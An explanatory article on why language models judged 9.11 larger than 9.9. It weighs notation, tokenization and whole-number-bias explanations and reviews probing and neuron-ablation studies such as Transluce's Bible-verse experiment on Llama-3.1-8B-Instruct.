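# Tracing a language model's wrong answer to its internal sources: the 9.11 versus 9.9 error

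## The error, and what it means to find its source

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, continue text. They learn which words and symbols tend to follow which from a very large body of writing. In July 2024, users noticed that many leading models answered 9.11 when asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger. The correct answer is 9.9, because nine tenths is more than eleven hundredths. The mistake is small and easy to reproduce, so it is a convenient test case for the harder problem of tracing a wrong answer to the parts of a model, or of its training, that produced it.

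### How the error became known

People, too, occasionally mistake 13.11 for a larger number than 13.8. On 13 July 2024, an episode of the Chinese singing competition "Singer" placed Sun Nan third with 13.8% of the vote, just ahead of the American performer Chanté Moore with 13.11%. Some viewers protested that 13.11 was the larger number and that Moore should have finished higher. According to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Talent Show Exposes Stupidity of AI — and Some Humans*, hashtags about the dispute drew hundreds of millions of views on Weibo, and 8% of the 5,191 respondents to one online poll sided with the protesters.

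Other viewers put the question to chatbots. The Chinese news outlet Yicai asked 12 models whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger, and eight answered 9.11, among them ChatGPT, ByteDance's Doubao and Moonshot AI's Kimi. The test spread further after Bill Yuchen Lin, a researcher at the Allen Institute, and Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, posted about it on X. *Maths test stumps AI models*, a South China Morning Post story reprinted in The Star, lists OpenAI's GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Mistral AI model among the models that answered incorrectly.

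These trials were informal, and the replies were inconsistent. Doubao failed in Yicai's test but answered correctly when the South China Morning Post used an example about US$9.90 and US$9.11. Alibaba's Qwen was right in both tests, but in the newspaper's trial it ran a short Python program, so that success tells us little about how the model itself handles decimals. ChatGPT and Kimi switched to the right answer once users added the words "in terms of numerical value", according to TechNode's *Large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024). A score of eight wrong out of 12 is also weak evidence by itself, because 12 coin tosses produce eight or more heads about one time in five.

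Controlled prompts give better evidence that the error follows a pattern. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that anyone can download and inspect. The model answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8 when the question came in a chat or question-and-answer format, but answered correctly when the same comparison came in a simpler format. If the model merely lacked the concept of a decimal, its answer should not depend on the prompt's format.

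The answer looks strange mainly because the same systems do well on Olympiad mathematics. Karpathy makes this comparison in his February 2025 talk *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT* and describes the models' ability as jagged, with holes in unexpected places. Goodside explained the public reaction by saying that developers had already reduced the familiar arithmetic failures so far that the remaining ones were "newly shocking to users".

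### The candidate explanations

In several valid systems of notation, 9.11 comes after 9.9. The point, or whatever mark is used instead, separates two whole numbers, so 9.11 follows 9.9 because 11 is greater than 9.

| Convention | 9.9 stands for | 9.11 stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Software versions | version 9, minor release 9 | version 9, minor release 11 |
| Dates, month first | 9 September | 11 September |
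| Dates, day first | 9 September | 9 November |
| Chapter and verse | chapter 9, verse 9 | chapter 9, verse 11 |
| Numbered sections | chapter 9, section 9 | chapter 9, section 11 |

For software, *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, a widely used specification, explicitly requires each element of a version number to increase numerically, as in 1.9.0, 1.10.0, 1.11.0. Some programs number their releases as decimals, 1.8 and then 1.81, so the reader has to know which convention applies. Models learn from text that contains all these notations, and they might apply one where the question calls for ordinary decimals. The best-known diagnosis of the error attributes it to internal units that respond to Bible verses and dates. Such a unit would be a spurious source, meaning something inside the model that affects the answer although it is irrelevant to the question.

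Two other explanations would predict the error even in a model whose training text didn't include the Bible or release notes.

One explanation is that the model treats the digits after the point as a whole number and compares 11 with 9. Zhang (2024) gave this explanation in *Large language models, not good mathematicians at least present*, published in China Daily within days of the dispute. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) includes a case study in which a model's reply matches this explanation. Asked about 9.11 and 9.8, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct first wrote that the whole parts are equal, then added, "Since 11 is greater than 8, .11 is greater than .8."

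A model's written reasoning, including that sentence, is itself output and need not describe the computation that led to the answer. Sixth Tone noted that the chatbots that failed Yicai's test gave a wide range of justifications, which would be odd if they were all reporting the same cause. ChatGPT also seemed to do better at comparing 13.80 with 13.11 than 13.8 with 13.11. Both the whole-number account and the version-number account predict this, since 80 is more than 11, so the result doesn't help us choose between them.

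The other explanation starts with how a model receives text. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. In the usual method, tokens are strings of characters that often occur together, whatever their mathematical role. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, a survey of number handling, Ni (2026) points out that 9.11 often becomes the three tokens "9", "." and "11", while 9.9 becomes "9", "." and "9". On Ni's account, the model compares the last tokens, "11" and "9", and therefore answers that 9.11 is larger.

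Tokenization probably matters, but it cannot fully explain the error. Token IDs are arbitrary labels, so the model must have learned from text that "11" is greater than "9". Ni also reports that Llama 3 replaced the usual method of tokenizing numerals with a fixed three-digit scheme, and says such choices help models compare magnitudes. Yet Sandoval's failing model belongs to the Llama 3 family, and it got the comparison right or wrong depending on the format of the prompt. If "11" is one token in both formats, the split alone cannot account for the difference. The error also requires the model to treat "11" as a unit, because comparing the strings character by character, as an alphabetical sort does, would correctly place 9.11 before 9.9.

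Both explanations can be true. The tokenizer may encode 11 as a single token, and training on version numbers, Bible verses and dates may strengthen the model's tendency to compare such tokens as whole numbers. To find out how much each contributes, researchers have to examine the model's internal computation between the question and the answer.

### One pass through the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. The tokenizer cuts the question "Which is bigger, 9.9 or 9.11?" into about a dozen tokens, including "9", "." and "11", and replaces each with its label. The model then looks up a vector for each label, a list of numbers that is typically thousands long. The "9" before a decimal point and the "9" after it are the same token, so their vectors start out the same apart from any information about position.

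Each token's vector then travels up through the layers, and every layer adds its output to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. If x is the vector at one token on entering a layer, the vector on leaving it is

x + (output of the attention heads) + (output of the neurons).

An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes a weight for each earlier token, takes a weighted average of information from their vectors, and adds the result to the current token's stream. In the decimal question, one head might add to the stream of the token "11" the information that a point and a 9 come before it. Another might bring information about both numbers to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. Each layer has many heads working in parallel, 32 in the model Sandoval studied.

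The neurons are in the second half of the layer, the feed-forward or MLP ("multilayer perceptron") part. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream at its own token and passes it through a simple function to get a single number, its activation. It then multiplies its own fixed vector by that activation and adds the result to the stream. Karpathy warns that the comparison with nerve cells is loose, because these units have no memory and the whole network is a fixed function from input to output.

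After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary has 100,277 entries. A standard formula then gives each token t a probability of exp(z_t) divided by the sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary, where z_t is the logit of t. The program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The same question can therefore produce different answers, which is one reason to distrust single trials.

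Suppose the reply begins directly with the number. The tokens "9" and "." come first whichever number the model gives, so the choice falls on the next pass, where "11" competes with "9". Only the difference between their logits matters for the odds:

P("11") / P("9") = exp(z_11 − z_9).

When the difference z_11 − z_9 is zero, the two tokens are equally likely, and when it is 2, the wrong token is about seven times as likely as the right one. We can then search for the source of the error by asking which parts of the model raised this difference, and by how much. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the source is harder to trace, because the comparison may happen over many forward passes and the final one may do little more than copy a conclusion the model has already written.

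### The tools, and three questions to ask with them

A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations that responds to something a person can describe, such as dates or negative numbers. It may be a single neuron or a pattern across many neurons. In older work on explaining models, the term usually means a part of the input, such as a pixel or a word.

Attribution estimates how much a unit's activation contributed to a chosen output. In the simplest case, a neuron's direct contribution to z_11 − z_9 is its activation multiplied by the effect of one unit of its output vector on that difference. A neuron with an activation of 3 and an effect of 0.1 adds 0.3 in favour of the wrong answer. Its indirect effects, through later layers, are harder to estimate.

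Ablation replaces a unit's activation with zero or an average value so that researchers can see how the answer changes. It intervenes on the model, whereas attribution may only be a calculation. But if two neurons are each enough to produce the error, switching off either one alone does not change the answer, so ablating one neuron at a time can miss both.

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a quantity from a model's activations. In a February 2026 Bau Lab lecture, computer scientist David Bau describes a linear probe as a weighted sum of the neurons. Researchers might train a probe to recover the value 9.11 from the residual stream at "11". Success would show that the information is there, but not that the model uses it.

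With these tools, a researcher can ask which internal units push towards the wrong answer, what those units represent, and which training data produced them. Discussions of the decimal error tend to conflate these questions. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) distinguish attribution to internal components, to training data and to the input. They argue that the methods share most of their mathematics, since all of them assign scores by altering something, taking gradients (rates of change) or fitting a linear approximation. But a component's high score does not show what it responds to, so establishing what it represents requires separate evidence.

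That evidence usually comes from texts on which a unit is strongly active. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to describe neurons and released its descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. Researchers can use them to search the whole model for neurons connected with, say, scripture. But a label such as "Bible-verse neuron" rests on a short summary of examples, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. If ablating a neuron with that label changes the answer from 9.11 to 9.9, the neuron contributed to the error, but the experiment doesn't show whether it did so because it responds to 9.11 as a Bible verse or because it also responds to numbered lists.

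The inference also fails in the other direction. A probe might recover the correct sizes of both numbers from the residual stream of a model that goes on to answer 9.11. Ni summarizes earlier probing work as showing that magnitude is partly readable from the deeper layers, so this is a real possibility. The model would then represent the right values, and the fault would lie in whatever fails to use them or in something stronger that overrides them.

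It is also hard to trace the error to particular training data. Even if a neuron responds only to verse references, its effect on decimals may not come from the Bible, since commentaries and sermons use the same references. The direct test is to remove some of the data, retrain the model and compare the answers. Zhang and colleagues say the main limitation of doing this for each example in turn is the retraining it requires. It is infeasible for a model such as Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, so researchers estimate the effect of removing data instead. Even if an estimate pointed to software release notes, it would not show which neurons or heads produce the error, because training adjusts parameters throughout the network.

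## Error patterns and number representations

Researchers can learn a lot about the decimal error without changing anything inside a model. They can vary the question and record which versions the model gets wrong, which shows what kind of rule its answers follow. They can also read the model's activations as it processes the question to see what information they contain about the two numbers.

### Whether current models still make the error

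By mid-2025, leading models usually answered the original question correctly. Liang (2025), in *9.9 vs 9.11*, asked it to a group of models that included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and all of them chose 9.9. The post, from a company that sells model-testing software, covers only this pair of numbers. The pair had been famous for a year, so the models may have learned the answer from text about the puzzle without getting better at decimals in general.

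*Which one is larger?* (2025), a personal log of model tests from August 2025, uses 3.11 and 3.9 instead for this reason.

| Model | Written reasoning before the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | no | wrong |
| GPT-5 | yes | right |
| gpt-oss-20b, low or medium effort | yes | wrong both times |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | yes | right |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | yes | wrong |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | yes | right |
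| Gemma 3 27B | no | wrong |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | no | wrong |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | no | wrong |

All four models that answered directly were wrong, and so were three of the six runs with reasoning. Each result seems to come from one trial, and most of the open models ran in a compressed form that can reduce accuracy. The new pair is also ambiguous because 3.9 and 3.11 are both releases of the programming language Python. In its reasoning mode, GPT-5 gave both readings and asked which one the user meant, and that reply is logged as a success.

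More reasoning did not reliably help. The high-effort run of gpt-oss-20b succeeded with 853 tokens, but the DeepSeek model failed after 5,788. The content of the reasoning seems to matter more than its length. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) reproduces a reply in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, correctly places 8.9 above 8.11 by rewriting 0.9 as 0.90. Once both decimals have two digits, even comparing them as whole numbers gives the right answer, since 90 is greater than 11. The larger Qwen model that reasoned "11 is greater than 8" skipped the rewriting step.

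The same difficulty appears in subtraction. In *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports giving the equation 5.9 = x + 5.11 to each of several GPT-5 models fifty times. The version without a reasoning mode, gpt-5-chat-latest, solved it 4 times. GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting solved it 47 times, and the smaller mini and nano models solved it every time. A model therefore doesn't need a long chain of reasoning to solve the equation, and some of the gap may come from how OpenAI trained the different versions. Another user found that the chat model got 5.9 − 5.11 wrong but 5.90 − 5.11 right, so padding with a zero helped here too.

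*GPT-5 fails a very simple math question*, a second forum thread, reports that GPT-5 gave −0.2 as the solution to 5.10 + x = 5.9. The correct answer is 0.8, so the reply is 1 too low. A model that treated the digits after the point only as whole numbers would compute 9 − 10 and get something like −0.1 or −0.01. The negative sign fits the mistaken belief that 5.10 is the larger number, but the digits look like ordinary decimal subtraction. If the report is accurate, the model read the digits after the point both as whole numbers and as decimals in the same calculation.

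For 2026 models the evidence is broader but less direct. *Number Cookbook* (2024) is a set of 17 kinds of task on integers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation, to be done without a calculator or other tools. Ni ran it on three 2026 model families. When the numbers were longer than the test's standard range, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 40.2% for GPT-5.4, from 82.2% to 50.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 92.5% to 63.4% for Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning. Extended reasoning nearly removed this drop for Gemini 3, which scored 86.4% within the standard range and 85.0% beyond it, but it slightly lowered the standard-range score and used about 21 times as many tokens.

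These totals combine many tasks, so they don't show how often a 2026 model fails on 9.9 and 9.11. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed above 90% on decimal comparison up to much longer numbers than the other two models did. The strongest current models usually reason before they answer and probably rarely make the original mistake. The clearest recent failures come from smaller models and from larger ones that answer immediately.

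### Wording, order and context

Changing the format of a prompt can change a model's answer even when the arithmetic stays the same. One contributor to the forum thread on 5.9 = x + 5.11 found that gpt-5-chat-latest was right about 45% of the time when the prompt was on one line, but only about 10% of the time when the same words were spread over three. Sandoval found the same effect of prompt format in Llama, under more carefully controlled conditions.

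The position of the numbers in the prompt matters too, though the evidence from 2024 is inconsistent. *LLMs Misjudge Simple Number Comparison*, a repost by Java Tech Enthusiast, claims that putting the numbers before the question often restores the right answer. But the same post gives Goodside's wording as "9.11 and 9.9 – which is bigger?", which already puts the numbers first, and most models failed on it.

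Some models also tend to choose an answer by its position. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) reports that Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always picked the second of two numbers, whatever their values. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a strong preference for the first option in most of the models tested. A model that always picks the second number will wrongly choose 9.11 when asked about "9.9 or 9.11", which can be mistaken for a problem with decimals if the question is always asked in that order. Asking every question in both orders helps avoid this mistake.

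Earlier text in a conversation can reduce accuracy more than word order does. The United Nations University's *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem* reports that GPT-5 did worse on a simple algebra problem after seeing GPT-4o's incorrect reasoning. Models also bring in associations that the prompt doesn't mention. *Breaking the Ceiling of the LLM Community* (2024) prints several open models' replies to the decimal question, and one reply mentions that 9.11 is commonly associated with the attacks of 11 September 2001 but still correctly concludes that 9.9 is bigger. Finding such an association inside a model is therefore not enough to show that it caused a wrong answer.

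Models can also make the opposite error and read version numbers as decimals. When Liang asked "which version is bigger", Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 9.9 and explained it as decimal arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right answer, 9.11, but its explanation confused version numbers and decimals. Ignorance of version numbers is an unlikely cause. In *SemVerBench*, Chen and Liu (2026) tested six models in June 2026, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on whether a given software version satisfies a given requirement. The models scored at or near 100% on the basic rules and failed mainly on obscure ones. Supplying the relevant rule in the prompt fixed most of those failures. Chen and Liu suspect that the models had already learned the rules and failed to apply them, but note that their design cannot fully rule out that the prompt taught the models something new. The 2024 finding that adding "in terms of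 numerical value" fixed the decimal answer is ambiguous in the same way.

### The same mistake in schoolchildren

Teachers knew this error long before language models existed. A child who has learned to compare whole numbers may apply the same rule to decimals and say that 4.63 is larger than 4.8, because 63 is larger than 8. Education researchers call this whole-number bias. *MalruleLib* (2026), a library that turns students' mathematical misconceptions into executable rules, cites research on whole-number bias and on the conceptual basis of errors with decimals.

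Children's mistakes are useful here because different misconceptions produce different patterns of right and wrong answers. Some children think a shorter decimal is always larger, because tenths are bigger than hundredths. They get 9.9 and 9.11 right for the wrong reason, but get 9.1 and 9.22 wrong. Others compare the digits after the point as whole numbers, but have learned that a zero just after the point makes a number small. They get 9.9 and 9.11 wrong, but 9.09 and 9.1 right. A short list of well-chosen pairs can therefore identify a child's misconception, which no single question can do.

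The comparison with children has limits. A child typically learns whole numbers years before decimals, which is a natural explanation for the bias, whereas a language model is trained on text that mixes whole numbers, decimals, dates and version numbers. A child also doesn't usually abandon a misconception when two line breaks are removed from the question, but the models' answers match the whole-number rule on some prompts and not on others. This suggests competition between several learned patterns more than it suggests a single settled false belief.

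### A test that would separate the explanations

The same method can be applied to models. The following table lists what each explanation predicts for four pairs in a possible test; it does not report results. "Error" means that the model chooses the smaller decimal, and "no error" means that the explanation gives no reason to expect an error.

| Explanation | 9.9 v 9.11 | 40.9 v 40.11 | 170.9 v 170.11 | 9.09 v 9.1 |
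|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads the digits after the point as a whole number | error | error | error | error, if it reads 09 as 9 |
| The model compares the last tokens | error | error | error | depends on how it ranks "09" and "1" |
| Version numbers interfere | error | error | error | unclear, as leading zeros are unusual |
| Dates interfere | error | no error | no error | error |
| Bible verses interfere | error | error | no error | unclear, as verse references have no leading zero |
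| Correct answer | 9.9 | 40.9 | 170.9 | 9.1 |

Nearly everyone has used the first pair, but it is the least informative because all five explanations predict the same mistake. 40.11 cannot be a date, because no calendar has a fortieth month or a fortieth day of the month, but it can be a Bible verse, such as Isaiah 40:11. 170.11 can be neither, because Psalms, the book of the Bible with the most chapters, has only 150. If a model failed on 9.11 and 40.11 but got 170.11 right, that would be good evidence for the Bible-verse explanation. If it failed equally on all three, dates and verses would explain little of the error.

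Interference from dates predicts an error on the fourth pair, because dates often carry a leading zero and 9 September comes after 1 September. But a model that has learned what a zero after the decimal point means would get this pair right, even if it failed on the other three.

The test can refute some explanations more easily than it can confirm them. A unit that learned from real verse references might respond to anything shaped like one, including 170:11, so an error on the third pair would be evidence against a simple version of the Bible account but not every version. The number 170 is also rarer in text than 9, and rarity alone could make a comparison harder. The test would therefore need many pairs of each kind, with both rare and common whole parts, in both orders. It would also need pairs such as 9.1 and 9.22, where the longer decimal is larger, because otherwise a model that always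 chooses the shorter number would get a perfect score. A pair such as 9.05 and 9.7 would distinguish a model that always chooses the longer number, which picks 9.05, from one that reads the digits after the point as a whole number, which picks 9.7 because 7 is greater than 5.

Repeating one prompt many times can't replace testing many pairs of numbers. When the program always takes the most probable token, a thousand repetitions provide little more information than one. Researchers with access to the logits can also record the difference between those of the two candidate tokens, rather than only scoring each answer as right or wrong. That would show whether 40.11 reduces the wrong token's advantage even when the model still chooses it.

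### Does the tokenizer predict which pairs fail?

Llama 3's tokenizer keeps numbers up to 999 as single tokens. If the model compares the last tokens, as Ni's tokenization account holds, it should fail whenever the smaller decimal has the larger number after the decimal point. Sandoval tried five such pairs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the question-and-answer format: 9.8 and 9.11, 8.7 and 8.12, 7.85 and 7.9, 3.4 and 3.25, and 10.9 and 10.11. The account predicts errors on all five, but Llama made two, on 9.8 versus 9.11 and 10.9 versus 10.11.

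The comparison of 8.7 with 8.12 is the strongest evidence against the proposed explanations. It has the same form as 9.8 and 9.11, with one digit after the point against two, and the tokenizer treats both pairs alike, yet Llama got it right. Dates and Bible verses don't explain the difference either, since 8.12 can be read as 12 August and many books of the Bible have a verse 8:12. Both pairs Llama got wrong end in 11, which may be a clue or a coincidence. Five pairs are a small sample compared with the 1,280 questions in the test that accompanied the Bible-verse diagnosis.

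A defender of the account could reasonably reply that the tokens only make an error more likely, and that another factor sometimes prevents it. That factor would then have to explain most of why the model fails on 9.11 but not on 8.12.

Differences between tokenizers provide a second check, and they show that the mistake does not require a single token for 11. Cacioli reports that Llama 3 stores "10" as one token, while Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Phi split it into its two digits, with Mistral and Phi adding a token for the space. A model that receives 11 as "1" and "1" could compare the first digit after each decimal point, 1 against 9, and get the right answer. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose 9.11 over 9.8 in *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization*, so a model can assemble the number from its digits and then misuse it.

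Sandoval also measured error rates in other model families. Mistral-7B was wrong 20% of the time before instruction tuning (the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) and 25% after it, while Llama-3.1-8B was wrong 95% of the time before and 100% after. These results fit the tokenization account. The small Gemma models fit it less well, because their error rates fell from 80–85% before tuning to 5–10% after it. Tuning doesn't normally change how a tokenizer splits a decimal, so something else must have caused that drop. The figures are rough at best, since Sandoval says he ran each model ten times, and ten runs cannot produce an error rate of 85% or 5%.

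In 2026 tests, Ni found that models have different weaknesses, with Claude strong on comparing decimals and Gemini on counting digits. Ni interprets this as support for the tokenization account, but the models also differ in training data, size and much else. Isolating the tokenizer's effect would require training two models that are identical except for their tokenizers. On present evidence, tokenization may make the error more likely in some models, but it poorly predicts which pairs of numbers they will compare incorrectly.

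### How a probe is trained

Error patterns show what a model does with numbers, and probes offer a way to see what it has to work with. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activations contain the size of a number. They run the model on many prompts with known numbers and save the vector h from the residual stream at a chosen token and layer. They then look for a list of weights w and a constant b that make

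w · h + b

as close as possible to the true value y, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared errors. The model's own parameters stay fixed. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the first number is larger than the second, they pass the same weighted sum through a function that turns it into a probability. In both cases they then test the probe on numbers that it did not see in training, and repeat the exercise at each layer.

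The choice of y matters as much as the method, because a probe can only detect what it is trained to predict. Researchers have trained probes to predict a number's value, its digits, its spelling, or the result of a comparison.

### Digits and strings

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, first examined the errors of Llama 3 8B. When they gave it seven numbers to add, most of its wrong totals were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. A model that worked with approximate values should produce near misses. They then asked it to compare whole numbers that differ in only one digit. It was wrong on 6% of pairs that differed in the units, 3% in the tens, and 8% in the hundreds. If the model were comparing approximate sizes, it would make far fewer errors on pairs like 121 and 721 than on pairs like 121 and 122.

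These patterns suggested that the model stores each digit separately, so Levy and Geva trained a probe for each digit. The probes map a digit t to a point on a circle,

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)),

which puts 9 next to 0, as on a dial. With 1,800 numbers for training and 200 for testing, the probes recovered every digit of a number about 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. The same method in most other bases rarely exceeded 20%, and a probe for the whole value at once was right in fewer than 1% of cases. The two models split numbers differently, yet both gave the same result. Llama 3 has to have learned which digits make up the token "375".

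Sandoval cites this work as a possible mechanism for the decimal error, but representing numbers digit by digit does not by itself produce the error. Comparing 9.11 with 9.8 from the left gives 1 against 8 in the first decimal place, which correctly makes 9.8 larger. The error arises only if the model aligns the digits after the decimal point from the right, as it would for whole numbers, so that the first 1 in "11" counts as a ten. Using probes, Levy and Geva recovered digits in these same whole-number places (units, tens and hundreds). They studied only whole numbers and left fractions to later work, so their results don't show whether the representation changes when a decimal point comes first.

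The idea that models treat numbers partly as strings of characters has separate support. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with a numerical distance based on logarithms and with edit distance, which counts how many characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. The numbers 100 and 200 are close by edit distance because they differ in only one character.

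Numerical distance and edit distance together explained about 73% of the variation in the ratings. Alone, numerical distance explained 61% and edit distance 21%. The share explained by edit distance fell to about 16% when the prompt marked the numbers as integers and rose to 31% when it marked them as strings. Context thus shifted the balance between the two components without removing either. Similarly, a hint about the intended reading helps with the decimal error but may not eliminate it. Marjieh and colleagues also trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B and report that its activations reflect both kinds of distance.

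In their last experiment, Marjieh and colleagues report that the string component of models' number representations led them to wrong answers. A model had to choose whether 231 or 357 was closer to 331. The correct choice is 357, which is only 26 away, but 231 differs from 331 by a single character. This bias toward similar strings doesn't indicate which of two numbers a model will judge larger. The study makes it more plausible that a model partly applies the wrong notation to a decimal, but it doesn't identify that notation.

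### The step from one digit to two

The 9 in 9.9 and the 11 in 9.11 differ in length as well as value, and Cacioli's study suggests that length has an effect of its own. He measured the distances between the activations for different whole numbers in six models with between 3.8 and 9.2 billion parameters. In each model, a formula based on the logarithms of the numbers fitted these distances better when he added a fixed amount for pairs on opposite sides of 10. The same was true at 100, where the effect was roughly 4 to 13 times as large. Adding a fixed amount at 15, where the number of digits doesn't change, did not improve the fit.

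Llama 3 showed the effect at 10 even though it represents 9 and 10 as single tokens. The effect therefore doesn't require a change in the number of tokens, though such a change may strengthen it. When Cacioli asked models which of two numbers was larger, five of the six also had a larger gap between the two options' logits when the numbers were on opposite sides of the boundary.

The extra separation at 10 may contribute to the decimal error. If a model compares 9 with 11 as whole numbers, that separation could make it more confident in the wrong answer. But 7 and 12 also lie on opposite sides of the boundary, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly judged 8.7 to be larger than 8.12. The four strongest models in Cacioli's study also compared whole numbers with at least 99.9% accuracy, so the distortion did not noticeably impair their whole-number comparisons.

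### Information that is present but unused

Yuchi and colleagues found the sharpest contrast between probe accuracy and answer accuracy. They asked models to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A probe on the activations at the end of the question identified the larger number with 93.5% to 98.9% accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly 55% of the time, while the probe on its activations was 95% accurate.

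Yuchi and colleagues' results are weak grounds for concluding that a model has the right answer to the 9.11 question internally but fails to output it. The gap they found concerns mixed notation, and they report in a footnote that models compared numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy. That is hard to reconcile with Sandoval's finding that one of the same models consistently failed on 9.8 and 9.11. Yuchi and colleagues may have tested few pairs like this, or the worked example in their prompt may have helped the model interpret the numbers correctly.

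The probe also had an advantage over the model, because the researchers trained the probe on many labelled comparisons and gave the model only one example. When they trained the models on the task too, average accuracy rose from 57% to 92%. The two lowest scores came from the models that almost always chose the second number, so those scores are weak evidence of how well the models can compare numbers.

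The probe may also be making the comparison itself rather than detecting one the model made. If the activations contain the sizes of both numbers, a weighted sum can subtract one from the other. Yuchi and colleagues partly address this problem. For four of the seven models, a probe trained directly on the comparison did much better with close numbers than estimating each size and comparing the estimates. They take this as a sign that those models compute the comparison internally.

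Even then, later layers may not use a comparison that is present in the activations. Yuchi and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study and add that some accurate representations seem to appear too late in the network to affect the answer. Across models, the accuracy of probes on the first three layers predicted the accuracy of the models' stated answers well, but for some numbers the best probes were on layers near the top.

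To find out whether a model uses the representation a probe reads, researchers have to alter that representation. Levy and Geva ran a limited test of this kind in Llama 3 8B by changing one digit's representation so that 375 should become 325. The model produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. Editing the value along a straight line, as earlier work had proposed, succeeded in fewer than 1% of cases. The digit representation therefore affects the output, but something else must also affect it.

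In Cacioli's version of the test, the layer where digit count was easiest to read had less effect on the answer than an earlier layer, so the most readable layer may be the wrong place to look. He nudged the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. At layer 5, this changed the model's confidence by 0.62 on his logit scale. At layer 16, where the separation was much clearer, the same kind of nudge changed it by only 0.02.

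None of these four studies trained a probe on pairs such as 9.9 and 9.11. A natural next experiment would be to train a comparison probe on decimals of equal length, which the model compares reliably, and then apply it to the pairs the model gets wrong. If the probe ranked 9.9 above 9.11 while the model answered 9.11, the fault would probably lie in the later steps that turn a comparison into words. If the probe also ranked 9.11 higher, the model would already have made the mistake by the probed layer, and researchers could then examine earlier layers.

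## Switching off neurons: the Bible-verse experiment

The best-known attempt to trace the decimal error by changing a model's activations comes from Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for inspecting AI systems. In October 2024 the lab released Monitor, an interface that lists the neurons behind a model's answer and lets the user switch them off. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in the accompanying write-up, *Monitor*, that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compared pairs of decimals correctly 55% of the time, and 76% of the time after they switched off 500 neurons related to Bible verses.

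The Bible-verse diagnosis is based mainly on this result. In *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, a talk at NeurIPS 2024, Steinhardt presented Monitor as a tool for understanding why language models often say that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11. The experiment covers one fairly small model, so it can't by itself explain the error in language models generally. Even for that model, the explanation depends on how the researchers chose the 500 neurons and which questions they asked.

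### How the neurons got their labels

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all. That is too many for anyone to examine by hand, so Monitor uses descriptions that Choi and colleagues generated automatically.

To produce the descriptions, Choi and colleagues ran the model on short passages from chatbot conversations and web pages and recorded which passages activated each neuron most strongly. A language model read 10 to 20 of these passages and proposed a description, repeating this 25 times for each set of passages. A second model, the simulator, used each description to predict how active the neuron would be at every token of some new passages. A description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, and the database keeps the highest-scoring one. For one neuron in the last layer, a vague description about technical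 or context-specific words scored 0.04, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

Each neuron in fact has two descriptions. In Llama, a neuron's activation is the product of two quantities,

a = SiLU(w₁ · z) × (w₂ · z),

where z is the vector that the neuron reads from the residual stream, w₁ and w₂ are its two lists of weights, and SiLU(u) = u / (1 + e^(−u)). The second factor can be negative, so the activation can be too, and Choi and colleagues described the strongest positive and negative activations separately. One of their examples is a neuron that is strongly positive on phrases such as "east coast" and strongly negative on places in the Pacific Northwest. Setting such a neuron to zero outright would remove both responses, including the one that the researcher was not looking for.

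On a sample of 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and a human expert's scored 0.55. The simulator was trained on similar automatic descriptions, which may have raised their scores. With a simulator without that training, the automatic descriptions scored 0.38 and the expert's 0.34. A correlation of 0.61 accounts for about 37% of the variation in a neuron's activation, so a typical description leaves out much of what the neuron does.

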